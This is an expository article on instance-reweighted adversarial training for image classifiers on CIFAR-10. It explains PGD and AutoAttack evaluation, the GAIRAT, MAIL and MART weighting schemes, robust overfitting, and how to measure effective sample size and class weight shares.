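# Instance weights in adversarial training: how rescaling the loss favours some training examples and leaves a model open to attack

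## Adversarial training and the loss of a single example

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier harder to fool. Instead of the original photographs, an image classifier learns from copies that an attack has changed very slightly, in whatever way most pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method its present form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, still calls it the most reliable known defence.

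Instance-reweighted adversarial training differs from standard adversarial training only in that it multiplies each training example's loss by a number, so that some examples influence the network more than others. The usual reasoning is that a network has limited capacity and should use it on the examples nearest the boundary between classes, which are the easiest to attack. Whether this works depends a good deal on how one attacks the trained model.

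### The threat model and the loss

An adversarial example is an image that the classifier labels wrongly, even though it lies close to an image x that the classifier labels correctly. The threat model defines "close". In the one used throughout, pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), and the attacker may change each value by at most ε = 8/255 while keeping it in that range. Ordinary image files store 256 levels per colour channel, so the attacker may shift each value by up to eight levels, which a person will rarely notice. The limit on the perturbation δ is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change to any single value. Some papers use 0.031 instead, which is slightly less than 8/255. The attacker also knows the network's parameters, unless stated otherwise. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

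The network outputs a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. The loss is near zero when p_y is near one, and grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero.

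Suppose there are three classes and the picture shows a cat. These invented numbers show what a successful perturbation does:

| | Cat (true) | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, clean image | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Probabilities, clean image | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Logits, perturbed image | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Probabilities, perturbed image | 0.331 | 0.547 | 0.122 |

The loss on the clean image is −log 0.665 = 0.41. On the perturbed image it is 1.10, and the network now answers "dog".

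The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is p_y − 1 for the true class and p_i for every other class i. For the perturbed cat, it is (−0.67, 0.55, 0.12). Applying the chain rule back through the network gives the gradient with respect to the parameters, which a trainer uses to lower the loss, and the gradient with respect to the pixels, which an attacker uses to raise it.

### Training against the worst case

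Mądry and colleagues put the two together in one objective. For n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, a network f with parameters θ and a loss ℓ, standard adversarial training (AT) looks for

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

The inner maximum is the attack on one image, and the outer minimum is the training of the network. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite the name, climbs the loss:

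1. Start from the clean image plus a random shift of each pixel value, within ±ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
4. Pull back any value that now lies more than ε from the original or off the brightness scale.

PGD-k repeats the last three steps k times. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two levels each. A pixel stored as 100 might start at 96 and, if the gradient kept the same sign, reach 108 after six steps. The seventh would take it to 110, and the projection would return it to 108.

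The trainer now treats the perturbed image as an ordinary training example and takes a gradient step on the parameters. The justification is Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at a true maximiser of the inner problem gives a descent direction for the whole objective. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold here, because common network components are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues conceded this and relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

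They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that uses only gradients of the loss. The conjecture has held up less well than the method. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced serious failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

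### Scoring a robust model

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack, so the figure depends on the attack used. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The last two figures are only upper bounds on the network's accuracy against a perfect attacker, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

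An attacker can also maximise a loss other than cross-entropy. The CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, here means PGD run on the highest wrong logit minus the true logit. This difference is positive when the network's answer is wrong. In the cat example, it is −1.0 for the clean image and +0.5 for the perturbed one. Cross-entropy has no fixed threshold between right and wrong answers. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46.8% accuracy under a 30-step CW attack, close to its PGD-20 score. When the two scores differ widely, one of the attacks is usually faulty.

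Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that defenders would no longer choose and tune their own tests. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD on cross-entropy that adjusts its own step size;
- the same search on a ratio of logit differences, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which queries the network up to 5,000 times with random changes and uses no gradients.

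An input counts as lost if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published deterministic models (ones without a random component). For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten percentage points. They proposed the ensemble as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

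AutoAttack has since become the usual test of robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and the variety of its attacks. Because AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble, it cannot include adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. The same paper repeats older advice that evaluators should run these as well.

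RobustBench gives a fair picture of where adversarial training stands. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected its 98 CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 threat model, published between 2018 and 2024. Their average accuracy is 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, so even it fails on about a quarter of test images under perturbations that people would barely see. Bunzel also found that the models were on average 7.59 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. A method that promised a few extra points of robust accuracy with no drawback would therefore appeal to many people.

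Gradient masking is one of two hazards that make such claims hard to check. It occurs when adversarial inputs exist but the model's gradients don't lead the attack to them. Cross-entropy is prone to this because, when the network gives the true class a probability very near 1, all the terms in the gradient shrink towards zero and can become exactly zero in finite arithmetic. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein tested a model by Atzmon and colleagues that had 81.30% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.67% under Croce and Hein's improved PGD on cross-entropy, but 40.22% under the full AutoAttack.

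Masking can also appear partway through training. Pan studied networks trained with a one-step attack, which takes little compute. These networks sometimes lose nearly all their robustness within an epoch, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. During one such collapse, accuracy under a weak three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while PGD-10 was breaking the model, so training would have seemed to be going very well if judged by the weak attack alone.

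The other hazard, robust overfitting, is slower and also affects multi-step training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training. Its robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the training loss kept falling. Keeping the early checkpoint avoided this drop and brought plain adversarial training level with TRADES, a more elaborate method then regarded as a clear advance (43.2% robust error against 43.4%). Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint using the test set, which slightly inflates its measured accuracy. Even so, when a new method beats a baseline by eight points, the whole gain may be due to overfitting in a baseline that was trained too long.

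Robust overfitting still occurs with some newer training recipes. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports it with Muon, a recent optimiser that speeds up learning in the early epochs, and recommends choosing the checkpoint by robust accuracy on held-out validation data. With the reformulated training objective in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), however, the last checkpoint performed about as well as the best one.

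### The instance weight

Standard adversarial training takes a plain average of the losses on the perturbed images. An instance weight is a non-negative number wᵢ that multiplies the loss of example i in that average:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), yᵢ)

Here x̃ᵢ is the perturbed image that the attack returned. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, write the objective this way and require the weights to average one. If every weight equals one, the objective is standard AT.

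In the training step the weight acts as a constant, so example i contributes wᵢ times its usual gradient. The perturbed cat had the logit gradient (−0.67, 0.55, 0.12). A weight of 3 turns this into about (−2.01, 1.64, 0.37), and a weight of 0.1 into about (−0.07, 0.05, 0.01). Both weights change the gradient's length but not its direction. A weight of zero removes the example from that step, though the trainer has already run the k gradient computations that perturbed it.

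PGD still searches for the perturbation that maximises the unweighted loss of each image separately. Including a positive weight in the search would make no difference, because multiplying the loss by a positive constant does not move its maximum or change the sign of its gradient, and PGD uses only the sign. The weights affect later attacks indirectly, by changing the network being attacked.

Examples with equal weights can still have unequal influence on training. The true-class term of the gradient has size 1 − p_y, which is 0.33 for the clean cat and 0.67 for the perturbed one. Cross-entropy therefore already gives badly classified examples more influence, and an instance weight multiplies each example's gradient by a further factor.

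Nor does the overall size of the weights favour any example. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, multiplying every weight by a constant c gives the update

θ ← θ − η (1/n) Σᵢ c wᵢ gᵢ = θ − (cη) (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the parameter gradient of example i. Doubling all the weights is the same as doubling the learning rate. (A penalty on large parameters complicates this slightly, since the weights do not multiply the penalty.) Only the ratios between weights can favour anyone, and they do so at someone else's expense. In a batch of four with weights 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is still one, but the first example holds 62.5% of the total weight and the last has no say.

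Researchers have not settled which examples should get more weight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues favour those near the decision boundary. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, reduce the weights of the examples with the highest adversarial loss because they think standard training already emphasises extreme cases too much. Their aim is somewhat different, since they want a network to withstand most random perturbations, even if it scores lower against the worst one.

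Doubts about the whole approach date back to 2021. The boundary-favouring method, GAIRAT, had achieved a reported 53.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, about seven points above standard AT. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the model and got 43.89% when the attacker multiplied the logits by ten during the search, which doesn't change the network's predicted classes. This raises the question of whether unequal weights make a network harder to fool in general or only with the attack used to evaluate it. If the gain was mostly specific to that attack, it is unclear whether any other choice of weights can beat equal ones under a test without the same weakness.

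## Choosing and computing the weights

### The case for unequal weights

GAIRAT starts from the claim that adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training, where capacity means how much a network can fit. In ordinary training, a ResNet-18 (a common image network with 18 layers) or the larger ResNet-50 easily fits the CIFAR-10 training set. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained such networks adversarially for 100 epochs in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, the networks still misclassified some of the perturbed training images. Larger networks reduced this error only slightly. With ε raised to 16/255, a ResNet-18 had trouble fitting even the clean images.

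Their explanation is that ordinary training has to get one point right per image, while adversarial training has to keep the network's answer steady over everything within ε of that point. They described this neighbourhood as exponentially large in the number of pixel values. That description is imprecise, since a cube with sides of 16/255 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image has almost no volume, but the training errors support the explanation without it. Robust overfitting is a harder problem for the capacity argument, because it implies that the network needs more than a better fit to the training set.

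Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tried to explain robust overfitting. They call an image attackable if it lies near the decision boundary and guarded if it lies far from it. During standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18, the number of guarded images grew steadily, with a sudden jump at epoch 30, when the learning rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01. From then on, the network already classified most of the perturbed images in a batch correctly. They argue that these images reinforce what the network has already learned and crowd out the few it still gets wrong, which leads to robust overfitting.

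Cross-entropy already gives badly classified examples a larger gradient, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that this is not enough in adversarial training because of what they call the blocking effect. In ordinary training, the size of the loss is a fair guide to how near an example is to the boundary. In adversarial training, the network is always trained on the worst perturbation that PGD found, and it learns to keep the loss on those inputs down. The loss then distinguishes important examples from unimportant ones less well, so the trainer needs a separate measure of importance. The argument is informal, and the effect can only be partial. A perturbed image whose true class still gets a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, against 1.10 for the perturbed cat, so the loss still separates the two.

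*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports training a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which were either the easiest, the hardest or a random set. With PGD training, the easiest images caused no robust overfitting, the random set caused some, and the hardest set caused much more. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that guarded examples drive overfitting. However, training only on hard images is more extreme than giving them larger weights, and the same paper concludes that hard examples can still help if the trainer uses them adaptively.

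### Counting attack steps

GAIRAT judges how close an image is to the boundary by how long it survives the attack that the trainer has to run anyway. For each image, the procedure is:

1. Start from the clean image and set the geometry value κ to zero.
2. If the network classifies the current image correctly, add one to κ.
3. Take one PGD step.
4. Go back to the check in step 2 until PGD has taken K steps, then return the final perturbed image along with κ.

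The check costs practically nothing, because PGD computes the logits at every step in any case.

With K = 10, κ is a whole number from 0 to 10. It is 0 if the network gets the clean image wrong, and 3 if the third step breaks it. The check comes before each step, so the procedure never checks the image that the tenth step produces. An example that only the last step breaks therefore scores 10, the same as one that PGD never breaks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues define κ as the smallest number of steps that PGD needs to fool the network. Except for never-broken examples, which have no such number, the count matches this definition if an image stays misclassified once broken. If a later step makes the network classify the image correctly again, κ goes up again.

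They treat κ times the step size as an estimate of the distance to the boundary. To support this, they took 1,000 training images from each class, reduced a robust network's logits to two dimensions and coloured each point by its κ. Images with a small κ mostly lay where two classes met, but the plot shows distances between logits rather than between images. Their ResNet-18 experiments used steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, so four steps in a constant direction reach the limit. Ten steps would add up to 20/255, which is beyond that limit. Above about 4, κ therefore reflects how long PGD has to search within the allowed region more than it reflects the distance to the boundary.

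### From steps to weights

The weight is a decreasing function of κ:

w(κ) = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))] / 2

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. The weight drops as κ increases, and λ sets where the drop occurs. For K = 10 and λ = −1, the formula reduces to (1 + tanh(4 − κ))/2, which is one half at κ = 4. At λ = 0, the halfway point moves to κ = 5.

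| κ | Weight at λ = 0 | Weight at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.000006 |

The trainer then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. Take a batch of ten in which two examples have κ = 2, one has κ = 4 and seven have κ = 10, with λ = −1. The raw weights add up to

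2 × 0.982 + 0.5 + 7 × 0.000006 ≈ 2.464

After division, each κ = 2 example has 39.9% of the total weight and the κ = 4 example has 20.3%. The seven guarded examples together have about 0.002%, compared with 70% under equal weights. The three attackable examples therefore determine almost all of the update. The effective sample size of this batch, which is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares, is about 2.8.

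Because of the division, an example's weight also depends on the other examples in its batch. In a batch of ten, the κ = 4 example would get nearly all the weight if the other nine were guarded, but only 5.4% if they had κ = 2. If all ten were guarded, each would get an equal share, because the tiny common factor cancels. Such extremes are rarer in real batches, which are larger.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues chose the tanh function by trial and called the best choice an open question. They also tried a straight line, 1 − κ/(K + 1), and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), applied to the same expression as the tanh. Since (1 + tanh z)/2 equals the sigmoid of 2z, the tanh weight is simply a steeper version of the sigmoid weight. For the batch above, the share of the total weight works out as follows:

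| Weight function | Two examples, κ = 2 | One example, κ = 4 | Seven examples, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Straight line | 56.3% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Sigmoid, λ = −1 | 77.3% | 21.9% | 0.8% |
| Tanh, λ = −1 | 79.7% | 20.3% | 0.002% |

The tanh weight gave the highest robust accuracy under PGD-20. Lowering λ, which moves still more of the weight to attackable examples, raised the PGD-20 score further, with some loss of accuracy on clean images. More extreme weighting improved robustness in these experiments, at least as measured by PGD. *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (2020) instead proposes a loss function that learns the weights during training, so nobody has to pick a formula in advance.

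GAIRAT sets all weights to one during an initial burn-in period, because κ is not very informative while the network still classifies badly. For the ResNet-18, the burn-in lasted 30 of 100 epochs and ended when the learning rate first dropped. A shorter burn-in gave more robustness under PGD-20 and slightly lower clean accuracy, while a longer one made the result more like standard adversarial training. Setting λ to infinity turns the weighting off. The code released with *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* accepts this value, so it is easy to train a baseline with equal weights and otherwise identical settings.

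Images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation have κ = 0 and receive the largest weight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues considered discarding those far on the wrong side of the boundary, since they may be outliers, but left this out of their method. A photograph of a dog mislabelled "cat" would therefore receive close to the maximum raw weight as long as the network classified it as "dog".

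### The gains first reported

The main test used a WRN-32-10, a much wider residual network than the ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0 here, with a burn-in of 60 epochs. They ran each method five times and reported the median accuracy, in per cent:

| | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT, best checkpoint | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
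| GAIRAT, best checkpoint | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 |
| Standard AT, last checkpoint | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| GAIRAT, last checkpoint | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 |

PGD+ is a longer attack with five random starts of 40 steps each. Under PGD-20, GAIRAT gained 5.85 points at the best checkpoint and 7.03 at the last, and lost a little over one point on clean images. Standard deviations between runs were about half a point or less, far too small to explain these differences. At the time, this looked like a large improvement for a change of a few lines of code.

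The figures don't quite support the claim about overfitting. GAIRAT's PGD-20 accuracy fell by 4.05 points from the best checkpoint to the last, compared with 5.23 for standard training, so the weights reduced overfitting but didn't eliminate it. Standard training reached 51.96% at its best checkpoint, less than two points below GAIRAT trained to the end. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues chose the best checkpoints on the test set, as Rice and colleagues did.

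Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also applied the weights to TRADES, which trains on the clean loss plus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the network's predictions for the clean and perturbed images differ. Here, the weights multiply only the clean loss. On a WRN-34-10, the weighting raised the best PGD-20 accuracy from 56.43% to 63.32%. Under PGD+, which uses more steps and restarts, the best accuracy rose only from 54.33% to 56.77%, so the stronger attack removed nearly two thirds of the gain. In the appendix, they report that the accuracy of the ResNet-18 models fell to around 40% under the CW attack, and attribute this to a mismatch between that attack and the one used in training.

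### Margins instead of step counts

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, agreed that examples near the boundary deserve larger weights, but thought κ was a poor way to find them. They called their method margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL).

One complaint is that κ is discrete. It takes only eleven values when K = 10, and the top value includes both safe examples and vulnerable ones that PGD failed to break. On CIFAR-10, Wang, Liu and colleagues found a few vulnerable examples among those with κ = 10, and GAIRAT gives these practically no weight.

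The other complaint is that κ depends on the path the attack takes. They illustrated this with one image on which PGD almost stopped making progress at step 14 and still had not succeeded after 50 steps. Its κ was therefore 50, the maximum, which would mark it as very safe. They then attacked it with a better optimiser, which carried over part of its previous movement (momentum) and searched for a good step size each time, and this attack succeeded at step 15. One image doesn't show how often this happens. Switching to the better optimiser would not fix κ, because its steps differ in length and counting them would mean even less.

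MAIL replaces the count with a probabilistic margin, which is the predicted probability of the true class minus that of the most likely wrong class:

PM = p_y − max over j ≠ y of p_j

The margin lies between −1 and 1, and is zero on the boundary. Wang, Liu and colleagues defined three versions, which the cat example can illustrate:

- The natural margin uses the clean image. For the cat, it is 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.42.
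- The adversarial margin uses the perturbed image, and gives 0.331 − 0.547 = −0.22.
- The difference margin is the true class's probability on the clean image minus its probability after κ attack steps. If the perturbed cat is the image at that step, this gives 0.665 − 0.331 = 0.33.

The difference margin can give a large weight to an example that is already safe. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on a clean image and 0.98 after all ten steps, the example is about as safe as any, yet its difference margin is only 0.01 and it would get one of the largest weights. With this measure, κ is also still needed to determine where to stop. Wang, Liu and colleagues mostly set the difference margin aside for another reason, that its range differs from that of the other two, and used the adversarial margin in their main experiments.

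All three margins are continuous, but the claim that they don't depend on the attack's path needs qualification. Only the natural margin is independent of the attack. The adversarial margin is determined by where the attack ends, but a stronger attack will often end somewhere else, which changes the margin.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also compared κ with the natural margin across the training set. Examples with κ = 7 and κ = 9 had similar typical margins, and margins varied widely within each group. They took this as a sign that κ is unstable. It could equally mean that the margin is a flawed measure, since neither quantity is the true distance to the boundary, which nobody can compute exactly for a network of this size.

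### The sigmoid weight

MAIL turns a margin into a weight with a sigmoid:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(γ(PM − β)))

The bias β is the margin at which the weight is one half, and the slope γ controls how sharply the weight drops around that margin. As in GAIRAT, the trainer normalises the weights within each batch and starts with a burn-in period, which here lasts 74 epochs.

The choice of β and γ strongly affects which images get large weights. For MAIL-AT, the version built on standard adversarial training, Wang, Liu and colleagues used γ = 10 and β = −0.5. A perturbed image exactly on the boundary then has a weight of 0.007, and the perturbed cat, which the network gets wrong, has 0.06. Large weights go to images that the attack has pushed well past the boundary, with a margin of −0.5 or lower, rather than to those closest to it. For MAIL-TRADES, which applies the weights to the KL term and leaves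 the clean loss alone, they used β = 0 and a much smaller γ of 2, so the weights change more gradually with the margin.

Suppose that the ten examples of a batch have these invented adversarial margins: two at −0.6, one at −0.3 and seven at 0.5.

| | Two examples, PM = −0.6 | One example, PM = −0.3 | Seven examples, PM = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-AT (γ = 10, β = −0.5) | 92.4% | 7.5% | 0.02% |
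| MAIL-TRADES (γ = 2, β = 0) | 37.8% | 15.9% | 46.3% |

MAIL-AT and MAIL-TRADES use the same formula but weight the training set very differently. MAIL-AT's weights are about as uneven as GAIRAT's. In MAIL-TRADES, the largest possible weight is only 7.4 times the smallest, so the formula in effect sets a minimum weight, and the safe examples keep nearly half the total weight.

Under PGD, the new measure improved accuracy only slightly over κ. With a ResNet-18, Wang, Liu and colleagues measured 55.25% accuracy under PGD-100 for MAIL-AT, 54.81% for GAIRAT and 48.91% for standard adversarial training. With a WRN-32-10, the figures were 58.86%, 58.74% and 49.43%, so GAIRAT, which uses κ, already achieved nearly all of the gain over equal weights. The researchers based most of their case for the margins on the CW attack and AutoAttack, under which GAIRAT did much worse than standard adversarial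 training.

Their own ablations also suggest that continuity isn't very important. With MAIL-TRADES on a ResNet-18, they replaced the sigmoid with a step function that gives a weight of 0.8 to examples with a margin at or below β and 0.2 to the rest. PGD-100 accuracy was 53.53%, compared with 53.68% for the sigmoid, a difference about as large as the standard deviation between runs. The coarse scale of κ is therefore unlikely to be its main defect, and a more plausible one is that it puts the wrong examples in its top category.

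Wang, Liu and colleagues warned that mislabelled images may harm MAIL more than they harm standard training, because MAIL gives these images unusually large weights and so pushes the network to fit the wrong labels. The same reasoning applies to GAIRAT.

### Weighting by confidence on the clean image

Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) is slightly older than GAIRAT and weights a different part of the loss. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) observed that, strictly speaking, only a correctly classified image can have an adversarial example. During training, the network misclassifies some clean images, and standard adversarial training perturbs them in the same way as the others.

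To see whether these images matter, they trained a small eight-layer network adversarially. It misclassified 13% of the clean training images. They set these aside as one group, picked an equally large group of correctly classified images, and retrained the network several times while treating one of the groups differently:

- Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed greatly reduced the final robustness under PGD-20. Leaving the correctly classified group unperturbed reduced it only slightly.
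- Perturbing the misclassified images with a weak one-step attack made almost no difference. Doing the same to the correctly classified group did some harm.
- Adding a KL term to the loss of the misclassified images improved robustness considerably. The same term helped less on the other group.

Wang, Zou and colleagues concluded that, for misclassified images, the choice of loss matters more than the strength of the attack. The KL term rewards the network for giving the same answer to the clean and the perturbed image. For an image that the network already classifies correctly, a stable answer and a correct answer under attack are the same thing, so the standard loss already covers it. They therefore wanted the term to act mainly on misclassified images. A hard yes-or-no condition is awkward to optimise, so they replaced it with 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability of the true class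 on the clean image. The loss for one example is

BCE(x̃, y) + c · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̃)) · (1 − p_y(x))

where x̃ is the perturbed image and c is a constant. They set c to 6 in their ablations and 5 in their main comparison on a small network. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the same objective and also uses 6. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the usual cross-entropy on the perturbed image plus −log(1 − q), where q is the probability of the most likely wrong class.

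For the cat, the cross-entropy is 1.10 and the extra term is −log(1 − 0.547) = 0.79, so the BCE is 1.89. The KL divergence is 0.24 and the weight is 1 − 0.665 = 0.335. With c = 6, the second part of the loss is 0.48. If the network had given the clean cat a probability of 0.95, the weight would have been 0.05 and the KL term would have been close to zero, but the BCE would still have had its full weight.

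GAIRAT and MAIL-AT can shrink an example's entire loss to almost nothing, whereas MART's weight can only switch off an additional term, so every example keeps its adversarial loss. Because MART's weight depends on the network's parameters and is not held constant in the training step, training can also lower the loss by making the network more confident about the clean image. These two differences make MART only a borderline case of instance weighting.

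On a WRN-34-10, Wang, Zou and colleagues reported 58.56% accuracy under PGD-20 at the best checkpoint and 57.39% at the last. Standard adversarial training reached 52.68% and 49.31%, and TRADES, which has a similar KL term without the weight, reached 56.40% and 53.16%. In their ablations, removing the factor 1 − p_y(x) noticeably reduced robustness, but so did removing the KL term or replacing the BCE with ordinary cross-entropy, so the weight accounts for only part of the improvement.

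Zhang, Zhu and colleagues later compared the two approaches by modifying MART. When they replaced the factor 1 − p_y(x) with their own weight based on κ, the result hardly changed. When they instead kept that factor and applied the κ weight to the cross-entropy on the perturbed image, accuracy under PGD-20 rose above MART's. The increase therefore came from weighting the loss that PGD-20 maximises when it attacks the trained model.

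## Measuring which examples the weights favour, and what the network then learns

How uneven the weights are depends on the network as well as the formula, because κ and the margin both depend on the current network. The same formula may therefore give most images similar weights at one stage of training and almost no weight at another. The trainer already computes the weights, so recording them takes little extra work.

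### How many examples still count

The simplest measurement is a histogram of the raw weights over one epoch, taken before the trainer divides them by the batch total. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) plots one for a GAIRAT network on the CIFAR-10 training set. About four-fifths of the images have weights below 0.2. With K = 10, a weight that low means a κ of at least 6 if λ = 0, or at least 5 if λ = −1, so the network still classifies these images correctly for about half of the attack or longer.

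The effective sample size reduces the unevenness to one number:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

This measure equals n when all n weights are equal, and m when m examples share the weight equally and the rest have none. For the earlier batch of ten, with three attackable examples and seven guarded ones, it was about 2.8.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n independent quantities each have variance σ², their plain average has variance σ²/n, and their weighted average has variance σ² Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)², which is σ²/n_eff. The gradient from this batch is therefore about as noisy as one from 2.8 equally weighted images, although the trainer has paid for attacks on ten. The other weight functions applied to the two invented batches give:

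| Weights | Effective sample size, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Equal | 10 |
| Straight line in κ | 4.7 |
| Sigmoid in κ, λ = −1 | 2.9 |
| Tanh in κ, λ = −1 | 2.8 |
| MAIL-AT | 2.3 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 7.9 |

Gao and colleagues' histogram gives only a rough range for the effective sample size. Suppose a fifth of the images had a weight of one. The effective sample size would be 20% of the training set if the rest had a weight of zero, and 56% if they all had a weight of 0.2. In a batch of 128, that is between 26 and 72 images. The true figure was probably nearer the lower end, because the tanh function falls so steeply.

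The effective sample size has two limitations. First, it depends only on the ratios between weights, so it is ten for a batch of ten guarded images and also for a batch of ten attackable ones. Logging the sum of the raw weights as well makes it possible to distinguish the two. Second, the variance argument assumes that all examples have gradients of similar size, but cross-entropy gives badly classified examples larger ones. Replacing wᵢ in the formula with wᵢ(1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability of the true class on the perturbed image, allows for this. If 1 − p_y is 0.7 for the two most attackable images in the batch, 0.5 for the third and 0.1 for the seven guarded ones, equal weights give 5.2 instead of 10, and the tanh weights give 2.6. By this measure, the weighting halves the effective sample size, whereas the formula with raw weights gives a reduction of nearly three quarters.

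### Which classes gain

The share of class c is the sum of its examples' weights divided by the sum of all weights. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so with equal weights every class has a 10% share. Unequal instance weights will usually change these shares, even though the formula has no term for class, because some classes are harder to defend than others. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022) report in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* that the robustness of trained networks differs by class. Their method uses this by training a small second network to compute each image's weight from its margins against all the classes, instead of only the closest one.

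If cat images have an average weight of 0.5 and ship images 0.1, the trainer is in effect using a class-weighted loss with a five-to-one ratio. Anyone who set that ratio by hand would expect the network to answer "cat" more often. Instance weights can easily create the same ratio without anyone noticing, so it's worth printing each of the ten classes' share of the total weight after every epoch.

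### Vulnerable to which attack?

GAIRAT and MAIL-AT both use the training attack to decide which images are vulnerable. Gao and colleagues tested whether another attack would pick out the same images. They measured an image's vulnerability to PGD by the probability of its true class after the attack, and its vulnerability to CW by that probability minus the highest probability of any wrong class. In a network they had trained with GAIRAT, the fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set most vulnerable to PGD (10,000 images) differed from the fifth most vulnerable to CW.

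They also drew two-dimensional maps of the network's outputs and coloured the vulnerable images by whether two measures agreed on them, with κ included in the comparison as a third measure. Images on which the measures disagreed dominated every map, both for the GAIRAT network and for a network trained with standard adversarial training. The disagreement therefore exists even without weighting, and GAIRAT's weights follow only one of the measures.

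Some of this disagreement may come from the measures rather than the attacks, because the two measures can rank the same perturbed images differently. Suppose a network classifies two perturbed images in a three-class problem. For the first, it gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.35 and 0.25. For the second, it gives the true class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The PGD measure ranks the first image as more vulnerable because 0.40 is below 0.45, even though the network classifies the first correctly and misclassifies the second. The margin ranks the second image as more vulnerable (−0.10 against +0.05).

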